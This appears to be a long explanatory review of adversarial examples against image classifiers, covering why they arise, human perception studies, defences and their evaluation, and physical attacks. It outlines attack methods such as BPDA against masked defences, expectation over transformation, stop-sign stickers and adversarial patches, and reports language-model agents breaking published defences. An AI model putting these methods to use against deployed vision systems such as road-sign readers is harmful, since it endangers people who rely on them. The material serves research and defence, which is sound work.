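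Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Each picture was all black (pixel value −1) or all white (+1) with a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule solves this task even if an attacker can change every pixel by 0.9. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture when an attacker changed the pixels by 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so overfitting caused the vulnerability.

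In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had claimed only that enough adversarial examples come from useful features for the problem to persist after any "bugs" are fixed, not that all of them do. They also argued that Nakkiran's result supports their view of transfer, because the examples that didn't transfer also failed as training data. Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was copying the old one through its labels, a process called distillation. The team answered that this restated their own hypothesis, because a network can pass on only what it has learned, and the copy would do badly on real photographs if the original's features were useless there.

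This exchange narrowed the central result but did not overturn it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, considers whether the patterns are real properties of the objects or artefacts, which the experiments did not settle. For instance, a trace left by a particular kind of camera could predict the label "cat" in both the training and the test photographs yet have nothing to do with cats. The formal definition of a non-robust feature is also loose. Ilyas and colleagues accept that it would include a robust feature mixed with useless noise, although such a mixture could not have produced their results.

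### More concepts than dimensions

Neither account describes how a network represents these patterns internally. Each layer turns the picture into a list of numbers, called activations, and many researchers think that a network represents a concept, or feature, such as "wheel" as a direction in the space of those numbers. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than the space has dimensions. The network ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 activations.

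The cost is interference. If feature i is active with strength aᵢ along a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is the interference from other features. Few features are active in an ordinary picture, so the sum stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once. Suppose the direction for "speed limit" overlaps by 0.05 with the direction of each of 200 unrelated features. Raising all 200 by 0.1 adds only 0.005 per feature to the reading, but 1.0 in total, perhaps as much as a real speed-limit sign would add. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear account, applied to the network's internal features.

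*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) measured the effect in very small networks, where vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. The paper drew no firm conclusion about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. A network can pack in more features when each one is rarer in the data, so they controlled superposition by varying rarity. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

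For a real network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction. They took versions of ResNet-18 that had undergone adversarial training with different budgets, and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time, which should be harder when more features overlap. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations more accurately for the more robust versions. PGD examples activated about 351 of the autoencoder's features in the last stage, compared with 126 for clean pictures. FGSM examples activated only 128, so an attack can work without a large increase in active features. Reconstruction error is also an indirect measure of superposition, and nobody has a method for changing superposition in a real network without changing anything else.

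Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more exact predictions. Their artificial task gives the network separate pieces of evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. The experimenter can therefore recompute the right answer after any change. The network must pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If Wₑ is the matrix that maps inputs to this layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions for the true and the wrong class, the most efficient change under an L2 limit is

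δ ∝ Wₑᵀ (wₖ − wⱼ)

They compared this formula with the changes that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Whether an attack transferred from one network to another depended on how the networks arranged their features. When the inputs were statistically independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the inputs forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

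The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target. When the layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of clean photographs correctly. With 10 dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap between classes in the last layer is therefore a poor guide to how attacks affect a network with enough dimensions, though features in earlier layers may still interfere. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

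### Whether people are fooled too

If adversarial changes carry real information about the classes, people might respond to them slightly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 participants in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, and found that adversarial pictures influenced people's choices. They computed targeted attacks on ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurred each picture roughly as the eye does. The changes were limited to 32 brightness steps out of 255, enough for people to notice but not to alter what the picture showed. Participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, which preserves its strength but breaks its match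 with the picture.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for an experiment of the same design, also with 38 participants. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) for adversarial pictures than for the upside-down control. Some of the difference may be because the changes hid important parts of the picture. With unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, participants still misidentified 13.5% of adversarial pictures and 8.9% of controls.

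Three further experiments, with between 389 and 396 participants each, avoided this problem. People saw two altered versions of one photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a particular class, such as a cat. In one experiment, the two versions were altered to make networks choose different wrong classes, so a person who noticed only that the pictures were damaged had no reason to prefer either. Participants' choices matched the networks' 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance in that experiment, and 3 to 7 points more often across all three. The effect grew with the budget, which ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps.

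These are small biases in forced choices, and nobody mistook a cat for a truck. The same kind of change can make an ordinary network wrong nearly every time. Results with more conspicuous images are disputed. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people guessed which labels machines had given to strange or visibly altered pictures. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of the agreement between people and machines to educated guesses from colour and other superficial cues, and reports that agreement fell to near chance under tighter controls. The paired-photograph experiments are less open to that objection because both pictures show the same object. They suggest that people and networks share some sensitivity to these patterns, but that the patterns influence them to very different degrees.

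### Which explanations can be true together

The three main accounts are largely compatible. Near-linearity explains how many small changes add up, non-robust features explain why some directions matter, and superposition explains how unrelated features can affect an answer. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected the last two accounts using a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, so it had fewer features to pack together. However, the experiment's design made this result likely, because attacks could change the input by up to 10% of its average length, more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take.

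Researchers disagree about where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues hold that the data and the attacker's budget determine whether a feature is robust. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust or non-robust, depending on how the network represents it. Their artificial task supports them, since widening one layer removed every adversarial example even though the data came from the same source. The relabelling experiment favours Ilyas and colleagues, because a second network should learn nothing about real photographs from accidental overlaps inside the first. Gorton and Lewis reply that the overlapping features are themselves useful. That would explain the result only if the second network arranged its features similarly, which researchers could test by comparing networks that learned the same data but arranged their features differently.

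Adversarial examples that still resemble natural data would also test the superposition explanation. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that exploit superposition to produce combinations of features that natural pictures never contain. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier evidence that adversarial examples also exist among natural-looking inputs, and concludes that non-robust features cannot be the full explanation. The same evidence would count against superposition as the only cause. The paper proposes that the set of inputs a machine assigns to one concept has far too many dimensions, and that robustness requires reducing them.

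High-dimensional geometry cannot fully explain adversarial examples in photographs. Older theories held that, whatever the classifier, this geometry puts almost every input close to one that the classifier gets wrong, which is provable for some data. But Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial training to produce a CIFAR-10 network that kept 70.9% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, where the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero. A shortage of training data fits better with the explanation based on non-robust features, because a network that must ignore those features gets less information from each picture and so should need more pictures to learn the same task.

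## Which defences hold up

Most defences against adversarial examples take one of three approaches (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, *AutoAdvExBench*, 2025). Developers train the classifier on adversarial examples, add a second program that detects and rejects them, or process each input to remove the attacker's changes before classifying it. Training on adversarial examples has held up best. Huang and colleagues point out that every model that does well on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, was trained this way.

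### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst change that the budget allows:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Training alternates between the attacker's problem, which is the maximum inside the brackets, and the developer's, which is the minimum outside. For each batch of pictures, the program holds the parameters fixed and attacks every picture with projected gradient descent (PGD), typically in ten steps. It then computes the loss on the attacked pictures, using their correct labels, and updates the parameters as in ordinary training. Because the update changes the network, the program has to compute new attacks for the next batch. A fixed collection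 of adversarial examples would mostly teach the network to resist attacks on an earlier version of itself.

Many recent models use a variant called TRADES. Its training loss is the loss on the clean picture plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. Weighting the penalty more heavily makes the network more robust but usually less accurate on clean pictures.

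Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that, with ten attack steps, each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Adversarial training also needs far more pictures than ordinary training. On a small training set, robust accuracy on the test pictures starts to fall partway through training, even though the training loss keeps improving and accuracy on clean pictures stays steady. The most effective remedy so far is synthetic data from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures.

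CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adding synthetic ones can make networks more robust. In figures that Huang and colleagues collected, a network trained without synthetic images reached 55.27% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. A similar network reached 63.35% with a million synthetic images, and 67.31% with 20 million and longer training. A larger network reached 70.69% with 50 million. The generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the gain required no new photographs.

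Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model to train the classifier, rewarding the classifier when its internal activations for an attacked picture resembled the diffusion model's activations for the original. With 50 million synthetic pictures, this raised a vision transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% and its clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%. The gain in clean accuracy is notable because methods that improve robustness often reduce it.

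Protection is strongest against the kind of change used in training. When Huang and colleagues tested that transformer with an L2 budget of 0.5 instead, it scored 73.68%. The 20 models on RobustBench's list for that budget average 76.36%, although many are older and smaller. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit with visible attacks. Networks trained on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric masks learned to cope with masks in new shapes but not in new colours.

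### Defences that only hid the slopes

Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that researchers later showed to be ineffective. The most common reason is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network sees it. A value of 123 becomes 128. If the attacker raises it to 123.01, it still becomes 128, so the slope is zero and PGD never moves. A developer who tests the defence with PGD will therefore measure high robust accuracy. But if the attacker lowers the value by 4, to 119, it rounds to 112, so the defence has turned a change of 4 into a change of 16 in the network's input.

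An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get around it. The attack program rounds the picture when it computes the network's output, but computes the slopes as though rounding left each value unchanged. The resulting slopes are approximate but usually point in a useful direction. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced this technique in 2018 as the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. For defences that change the input at random, they averaged the slopes over many random draws.

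BPDA is a kind of adaptive attack, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. If the defence includes a detector, for example, the attacker can add the detector's score to the loss and search for a picture that fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner broke ten detection methods in 2017. Carlini and colleagues count eight defences broken in the 2018 work, though the original abstract gave the number as seven, one of them only partly broken. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and others broke thirteen more, many of which had survived their inventors' own adaptive attacks. In 2022, another team broke nine defences that adjusted themselves to each input during use.

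The inventors' tests failed partly because a researcher who has spent months on a defence has little reason to spend as long trying to defeat it, and a badly designed attack gives a weak defence the same high score as a good one. In 2019, Carlini and others published a checklist for testing defences. They advise researchers to use several kinds of attack, design some for the defence in question and confirm that each search has run long enough to converge.

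### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, automates part of that checklist. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that a developer cannot weaken the test by choosing the settings badly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- an untargeted version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary training loss;
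- a targeted version that uses a ratio of differences between the raw class scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant does not flatten the slopes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help.

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four of AutoAttack's attacks. One of them, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so it can expose a defence that works only by hiding them. Bartoldson and colleagues report that robust accuracy is about one percentage point lower under AutoAttack than under a 40-step PGD attack, which takes much less computation.

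RobustBench ranks published models by this test. It excludes defences that make random choices or run an optimisation for each input, because standard attacks tend to make them look more robust than they are. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinarily trained network scores 94.78% on clean pictures and 0.0% under attack. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 scores 44.04% under attack, while three defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 0.3%.

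The highest entry confirmed by the strongest known attack is a 2024 model from Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026. The transformer that Huang and colleagues trained in February 2026 is 1.7 points less robust but 1.5 points more accurate on clean pictures, and it used 50 million synthetic pictures where Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million. On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, the best model from Huang and colleagues scored 56.42% under attack and 76.30% on clean pictures. The leaderboard's top ImageNet model had already reached 59.56% under attack by mid-2024.

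AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, so RobustBench has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated. That column shows how two additions to adversarially trained networks performed. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and the other addition is a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255, and the CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's list for that 100-class dataset.

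| Addition | Test set | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation layer | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases the addition seemed to help under AutoAttack, but under a better attack the network was slightly less robust than it had been without the addition. BPDA alone undid the gains from MeanSparse. For the differential-equation layer, adversarial examples made for the original network and transferred to the new one caused most of the drop in measured robustness. An improvement of one or two points under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness unless it comes from the training itself.

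### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not what the same network would have scored after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The last column of the table uses only models for which Bunzel found a score after ordinary training for exactly the same network design.

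| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean change in clean accuracy, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.5 points (30 models) |

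Bunzel also compared each model with the best ordinary classifier on record, which gives gaps of up to 29.5 points. Those gaps are a less reliable measure of the effect of adversarial training, because the best classifiers are often different designs trained on far more data. The averages also include old and failed defences, such as those that score almost nothing under AutoAttack. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on clean pictures, only 5.9 points below the record of 99.5%.

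Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on clean pictures depends on how often attacks occur. If a robust network loses 7.9 points on clean pictures and keeps 53.4% accuracy under attack, while its ordinary counterpart gets every attacked picture wrong, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about one picture in eight is an attack. A photo-sorting service will probably never face that rate. For a system that screens uploads for banned material, or a weapon's sensor, a single successful attack may do much more harm than many ordinary errors, so the robust network can be the better choice even when attacks are rarer.

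Retraining on adversarial examples can also damage vision-language models, which link pictures to text, by weakening their ability to recognise many kinds of object without further training. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the robustness by replacing the parts of CLIP, a widely used model of this type, one after another with those of an adversarially trained version. Replacing the first layer alone raised robust accuracy on one set of photographs from 0% to 55.0% at 4/255. Replacing the next component as well raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little.

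The first layer had learned to suppress fine detail, where much of an attacker's change lies. Changes to the deeper layers mostly hurt the model on kinds of pictures that the retraining had not included. Nie and colleagues therefore kept all of CLIP's original parameters and added only a blurring filter and a fixed adjustment near the input. This version beat a standard adversarially trained one by an average of 10.8 points on clean pictures and 4.4 points under attack across 16 test sets. The result suggests that part of the usual loss of accuracy comes from retraining more of the model than necessary. However, defences that filter the input have often failed against adaptive attacks, so other teams need to test the robustness figure.

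### How far scale can go

Larger networks and more data have improved almost everything else in machine learning, and Bartoldson and colleagues set out to measure what they do for robustness. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, using seven levels of picture quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. The basic form is

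L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains however large they become. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic pictures match real ones.

The formula implied that the previous record-holding network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more pictures with the same total computation, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their record of 73.71% took more computation, over 10^21 arithmetic operations.

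Further progress by the same route looks impractical. Even with unlimited, perfect synthetic images, matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 25,000 high-end AI chips about 3,000 years. Robust accuracy would then level off near 90%. An extrapolation this long is uncertain, and it assumes today's training methods and network designs. A better algorithm could greatly reduce the computation needed.

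To find out why accuracy should level off below 100%, the team looked at the 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. (Its clean accuracy implies that it misclassified about 630 of them without any attack.) Three people classified the attacked versions and then the originals. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. If people would classify the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the limit the formula predicts.

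Some of the attacked pictures no longer fitted their labels. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of four raters (the three people and the language model GPT-4) named the original class, or if one person named it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

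An attack on an ordinary network almost never has this effect, because it can exploit non-robust features. A robust network does not use most of these, so an attacker has to change features that people use too. The finding is partly encouraging, because some of the remaining "errors" are reasonable answers to altered pictures. It also means that a fixed limit on pixel changes is a poor definition of a harmless change, at least for pictures only 32 pixels wide.

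The human test was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The 90% figure also comes from pictures designed to fool a network. Attacks designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further, so the test does not measure human robustness in the same sense as network robustness. Still, the 26-point gap between the best network's 73.71% and a perfect score overstates how far that network is from human performance.

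Ordinary training on more data gives much weaker protection. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. Their attacks used masks, pasted objects, noise and changes of style, with no limit on how much they altered a picture. Ten times as much training data reduced the attacks' success rate by about 3.2 percentage points. Even at 22 billion pictures, their fitted formula gives a success rate of about 23%. These attacks were also much easier to withstand than AutoAttack, because they were not computed from the model's gradients.

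### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

A high AutoAttack score shows that four good attacks failed, but a better attack may still succeed. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated size alters the model's answer. The most widely used method of certifying large networks is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019.

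The method turns any classifier into a "smoothed" one. The program makes many copies of the input picture and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. If that label wins a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than one half, then no change with an L2 size below R can alter the answer:

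R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because an attacker who moves the picture also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the winning label cannot lose many votes. In the worst possible case, a change of size ‖δ‖ reduces its share from p to

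Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, a change of size 0.3 leaves the label with at least 75% of the votes. At 0.64 the share could fall to one half, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument does not depend on how the attacker finds the change or how the network works inside, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result.

However, the exact value of p is unknown, so the program has to estimate it by sampling. If 900 out of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the program can be 99.9% confident only that p is above about 0.87, which reduces the radius to 0.56. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies certifies a radius of no more than about 1.23. With 100,000 copies the maximum rises to about 1.9, but the network must run 100,000 times for each picture. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, name this computation as one of the method's main limitations.

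Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, or about 128 brightness steps, is enough to hide much of the picture, so the underlying classifier needs either special training or a program that removes the noise first. In 2023, Carlini, Tramèr and others used a ready-made diffusion model to remove the noise and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. Less noise would preserve more accuracy but shrink the certified radius.

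The certified changes are also very small when an attacker can alter every pixel. An L2 change of 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, shifts each value by less than half a brightness step, while the usual ImageNet test allows four steps. CIFAR-10 pictures have only 3,072 values, so the same L2 change shifts each value by about three steps, while the usual test allows eight.

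Other methods can certify robustness within the L∞ budget directly by calculating limits on each layer's output, but they greatly reduce accuracy. RobustBench lists a small network from 2020 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack reduces the network's accuracy to 32.64%, almost exactly the proven figure. But the network classifies only 44.73% of clean pictures correctly, the largest loss of accuracy in Bunzel's comparison. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences are either slow to run or less robust against actual attacks than the best adversarially trained models.

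Xia and colleagues extended smoothing to models that write text about pictures, which have no fixed list of labels to vote on. They average the image encoder's features over many noisy copies and prove a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the features of an attacked picture and those of the original. Let S be half of one plus the average cosine between the clean features and those of noisy copies. The cosine then stays at 0.5 or more for any L2 change up to

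R = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75) )

With σ = 0.5 and S = 0.95, this gives a radius of about 0.49. For a classifier that picks the label whose text features are closest to the picture's, the limit can be converted into a guarantee about the answer. For free text, the limit guarantees only that the features stay similar, so a model might still describe the picture wrongly.

### AI agents that break defences

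Testing a defence properly has required an expert to study its code and design an attack. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether language models can do this work. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and found 51 implementations, from 46 papers, that they could still run. They added 24 defences from a teaching course, rewritten to be short and easy to follow. For each defence, a language-model agent receives the code and 1,000 pictures, and must alter the pictures without exceeding a set limit on the changes. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls below half its original value.

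In the final version of the benchmark paper, published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching examples and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke nearly as many of the teaching examples (75%) but only 13% of the real defences, so success on tidy exercises was evidently a poor guide to success on the code that researchers publish.

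An earlier version of the paper recorded where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and computed slopes for 22. It made a one-step attack work on 13 and a full PGD attack work on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. Gradient masking also stopped them. When a defence included a step with no slope, one agent replaced the missing slope with the sum of the pixel values, which let the program run but gave the attack no useful direction. Giving an agent the paper that described the defence did not help.

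Some of the implementations were simplified or had poorly chosen settings, so a successful run does not prove that a defence is worthless. But each attempt cost only about $0.50 to $4, so a developer could afford to have agents attack a defence many times before publishing it, and so could an attacker afterwards. The published scores are also old. Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* provides logs for models from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and neither these logs nor the final paper covers a model from 2026. Later models are much better at working with unfamiliar code, which was the main obstacle in these tests, so agents can probably now break considerably more than 37%.

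## Attacks in the physical world

The attackers considered in the previous section could all edit an image file. An attacker in the physical world can alter only an object, and does not control the pixels a camera produces from it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulties of attacking a road sign under these conditions. A car's camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles, and in changing light and weather. The attacker can alter the sign but not the buildings behind it. The camera may not record a change of one or two brightness steps, so the attacker needs a stronger one. Printers also do not reproduce colours exactly.

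Early results suggested that these difficulties might protect real systems. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin and others printed adversarial pictures that still fooled a classifier through a phone camera, but the camera faced the page almost squarely. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, found that such pictures did not disrupt object detection from a moving platform. They believed that a car would misread an altered stop sign only from a small range of distances. They wrote that adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could build ones that worked under most viewing conditions.

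### Optimising over many views

In the same month, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed how to build examples that survive a wide range of views. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimises the average result over many simulated views of the altered object. If v stands for one view, and v(x′) for the picture that the camera would record of the altered object x′ in that view, the attacker's problem is:

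maximise over x′: E[ log P(target | v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x)) ]

Here E is the average over views drawn at random from a chosen range, and P is the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's target label. The function d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

Averaging over views changes which pattern the attacker prefers. Suppose pattern A gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in nine others, while pattern B gives it 0.6 in all ten. An attacker who optimised for the first view alone would choose A. But the average log probability is about −4.1 for A and −0.5 for B, so an attacker using expectation over transformation would choose B, which would probably work wherever the camera was.

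At each step of the search, the program draws a batch of views, computes the slopes for each and averages them. For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface, and each view is a computer rendering. Each pixel of a rendering is a weighted sum of colours in the pattern plus a constant, so the slopes are easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues let the object turn to any angle, varied the light from half to double strength, and allowed for camera noise and for printing errors of up to 30% in each colour.

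They tested the method on Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier whose parameters they knew. In simulation, they gave ten objects 20 random target labels each. The classifier chose the target label in 83.4% of views on average and the correct label in 1.1%. They then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, in colour and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16% and identified it correctly in 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59%, gave it another wrong label in 31% and identified it correctly in 10%. It had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

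These results answered the question that Lu and colleagues had raised, at least for a classifier that the attacker knows completely. However, an attack that works across a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change. There is also no guarantee that the attack will work outside the simulated range. The simulated turtle could turn freely, but the camera stayed between 2.5 and 3 units away from it, a far narrower range of distances than a car covers as it approaches a sign.

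### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues attacked full-sized road signs. They thought simulated views might miss some physical effects, so they optimised over real photographs of signs as well as artificial variations. They confined the changes to the sign's surface and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. Their best-known result is a real stop sign with a few black and white stickers designed to pass for graffiti.

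In the stationary test, the researchers photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. A network trained on 17 common American signs labelled it "speed limit 45" in all 15 photographs. Some results were close. In one, the network gave "speed limit 45" a score of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. A different set of stickers, shaped like lettering, succeeded in 10 of the 15. The black and white design succeeded in 12 of 15 against a second network, trained mostly on German signs.

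For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone on a car, began filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame. The first network assigned the attacker's label to 84.8% of those frames and the second to 87.5%.

News reports often presented this as an attack on self-driving cars, but no car acted on the answers. The researchers had built both networks themselves, knew all the parameters, and cropped the sign out of each frame by hand before classifying it. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly instead, the rate at which the networks chose the attacker's label averaged 70% and 60%. (The networks still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, which could also be dangerous.)

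A car cannot rely on hand-cropped pictures, so it needs a detector, a program that finds objects in a whole scene and labels them. Detectors seemed harder to attack because they place the box around an object imprecisely, which should disturb a finely tuned pattern. Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had co-written the sceptical paper five months earlier, reported a successful attack on two standard detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). The attack needed large changes to the signs, but it worked across video sequences and with some physical objects.

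### The adversarial patch

The turtle and the stop sign each required a pattern made for one object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a sticker that works in almost any scene. They again used expectation over transformation, but averaged over different photographs as well as the sticker's position, size and rotation. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

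Brown and colleagues think the patch works because an image classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several objects. It learns to label the most prominent one, and the patch is more prominent to it than any real object. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in at the same size, worked much less well. If this explanation is right, a detector, which labels each object separately, should report a toaster where the patch is and still find the banana.

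The attacker does not need to know the scene in advance, so one person could design a patch and others could download and print it. Knowing the classifier still mattered. The researchers optimised the demonstration patch on five networks, including VGG16. When they tried it on a commercial phone app whose network they did not know, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

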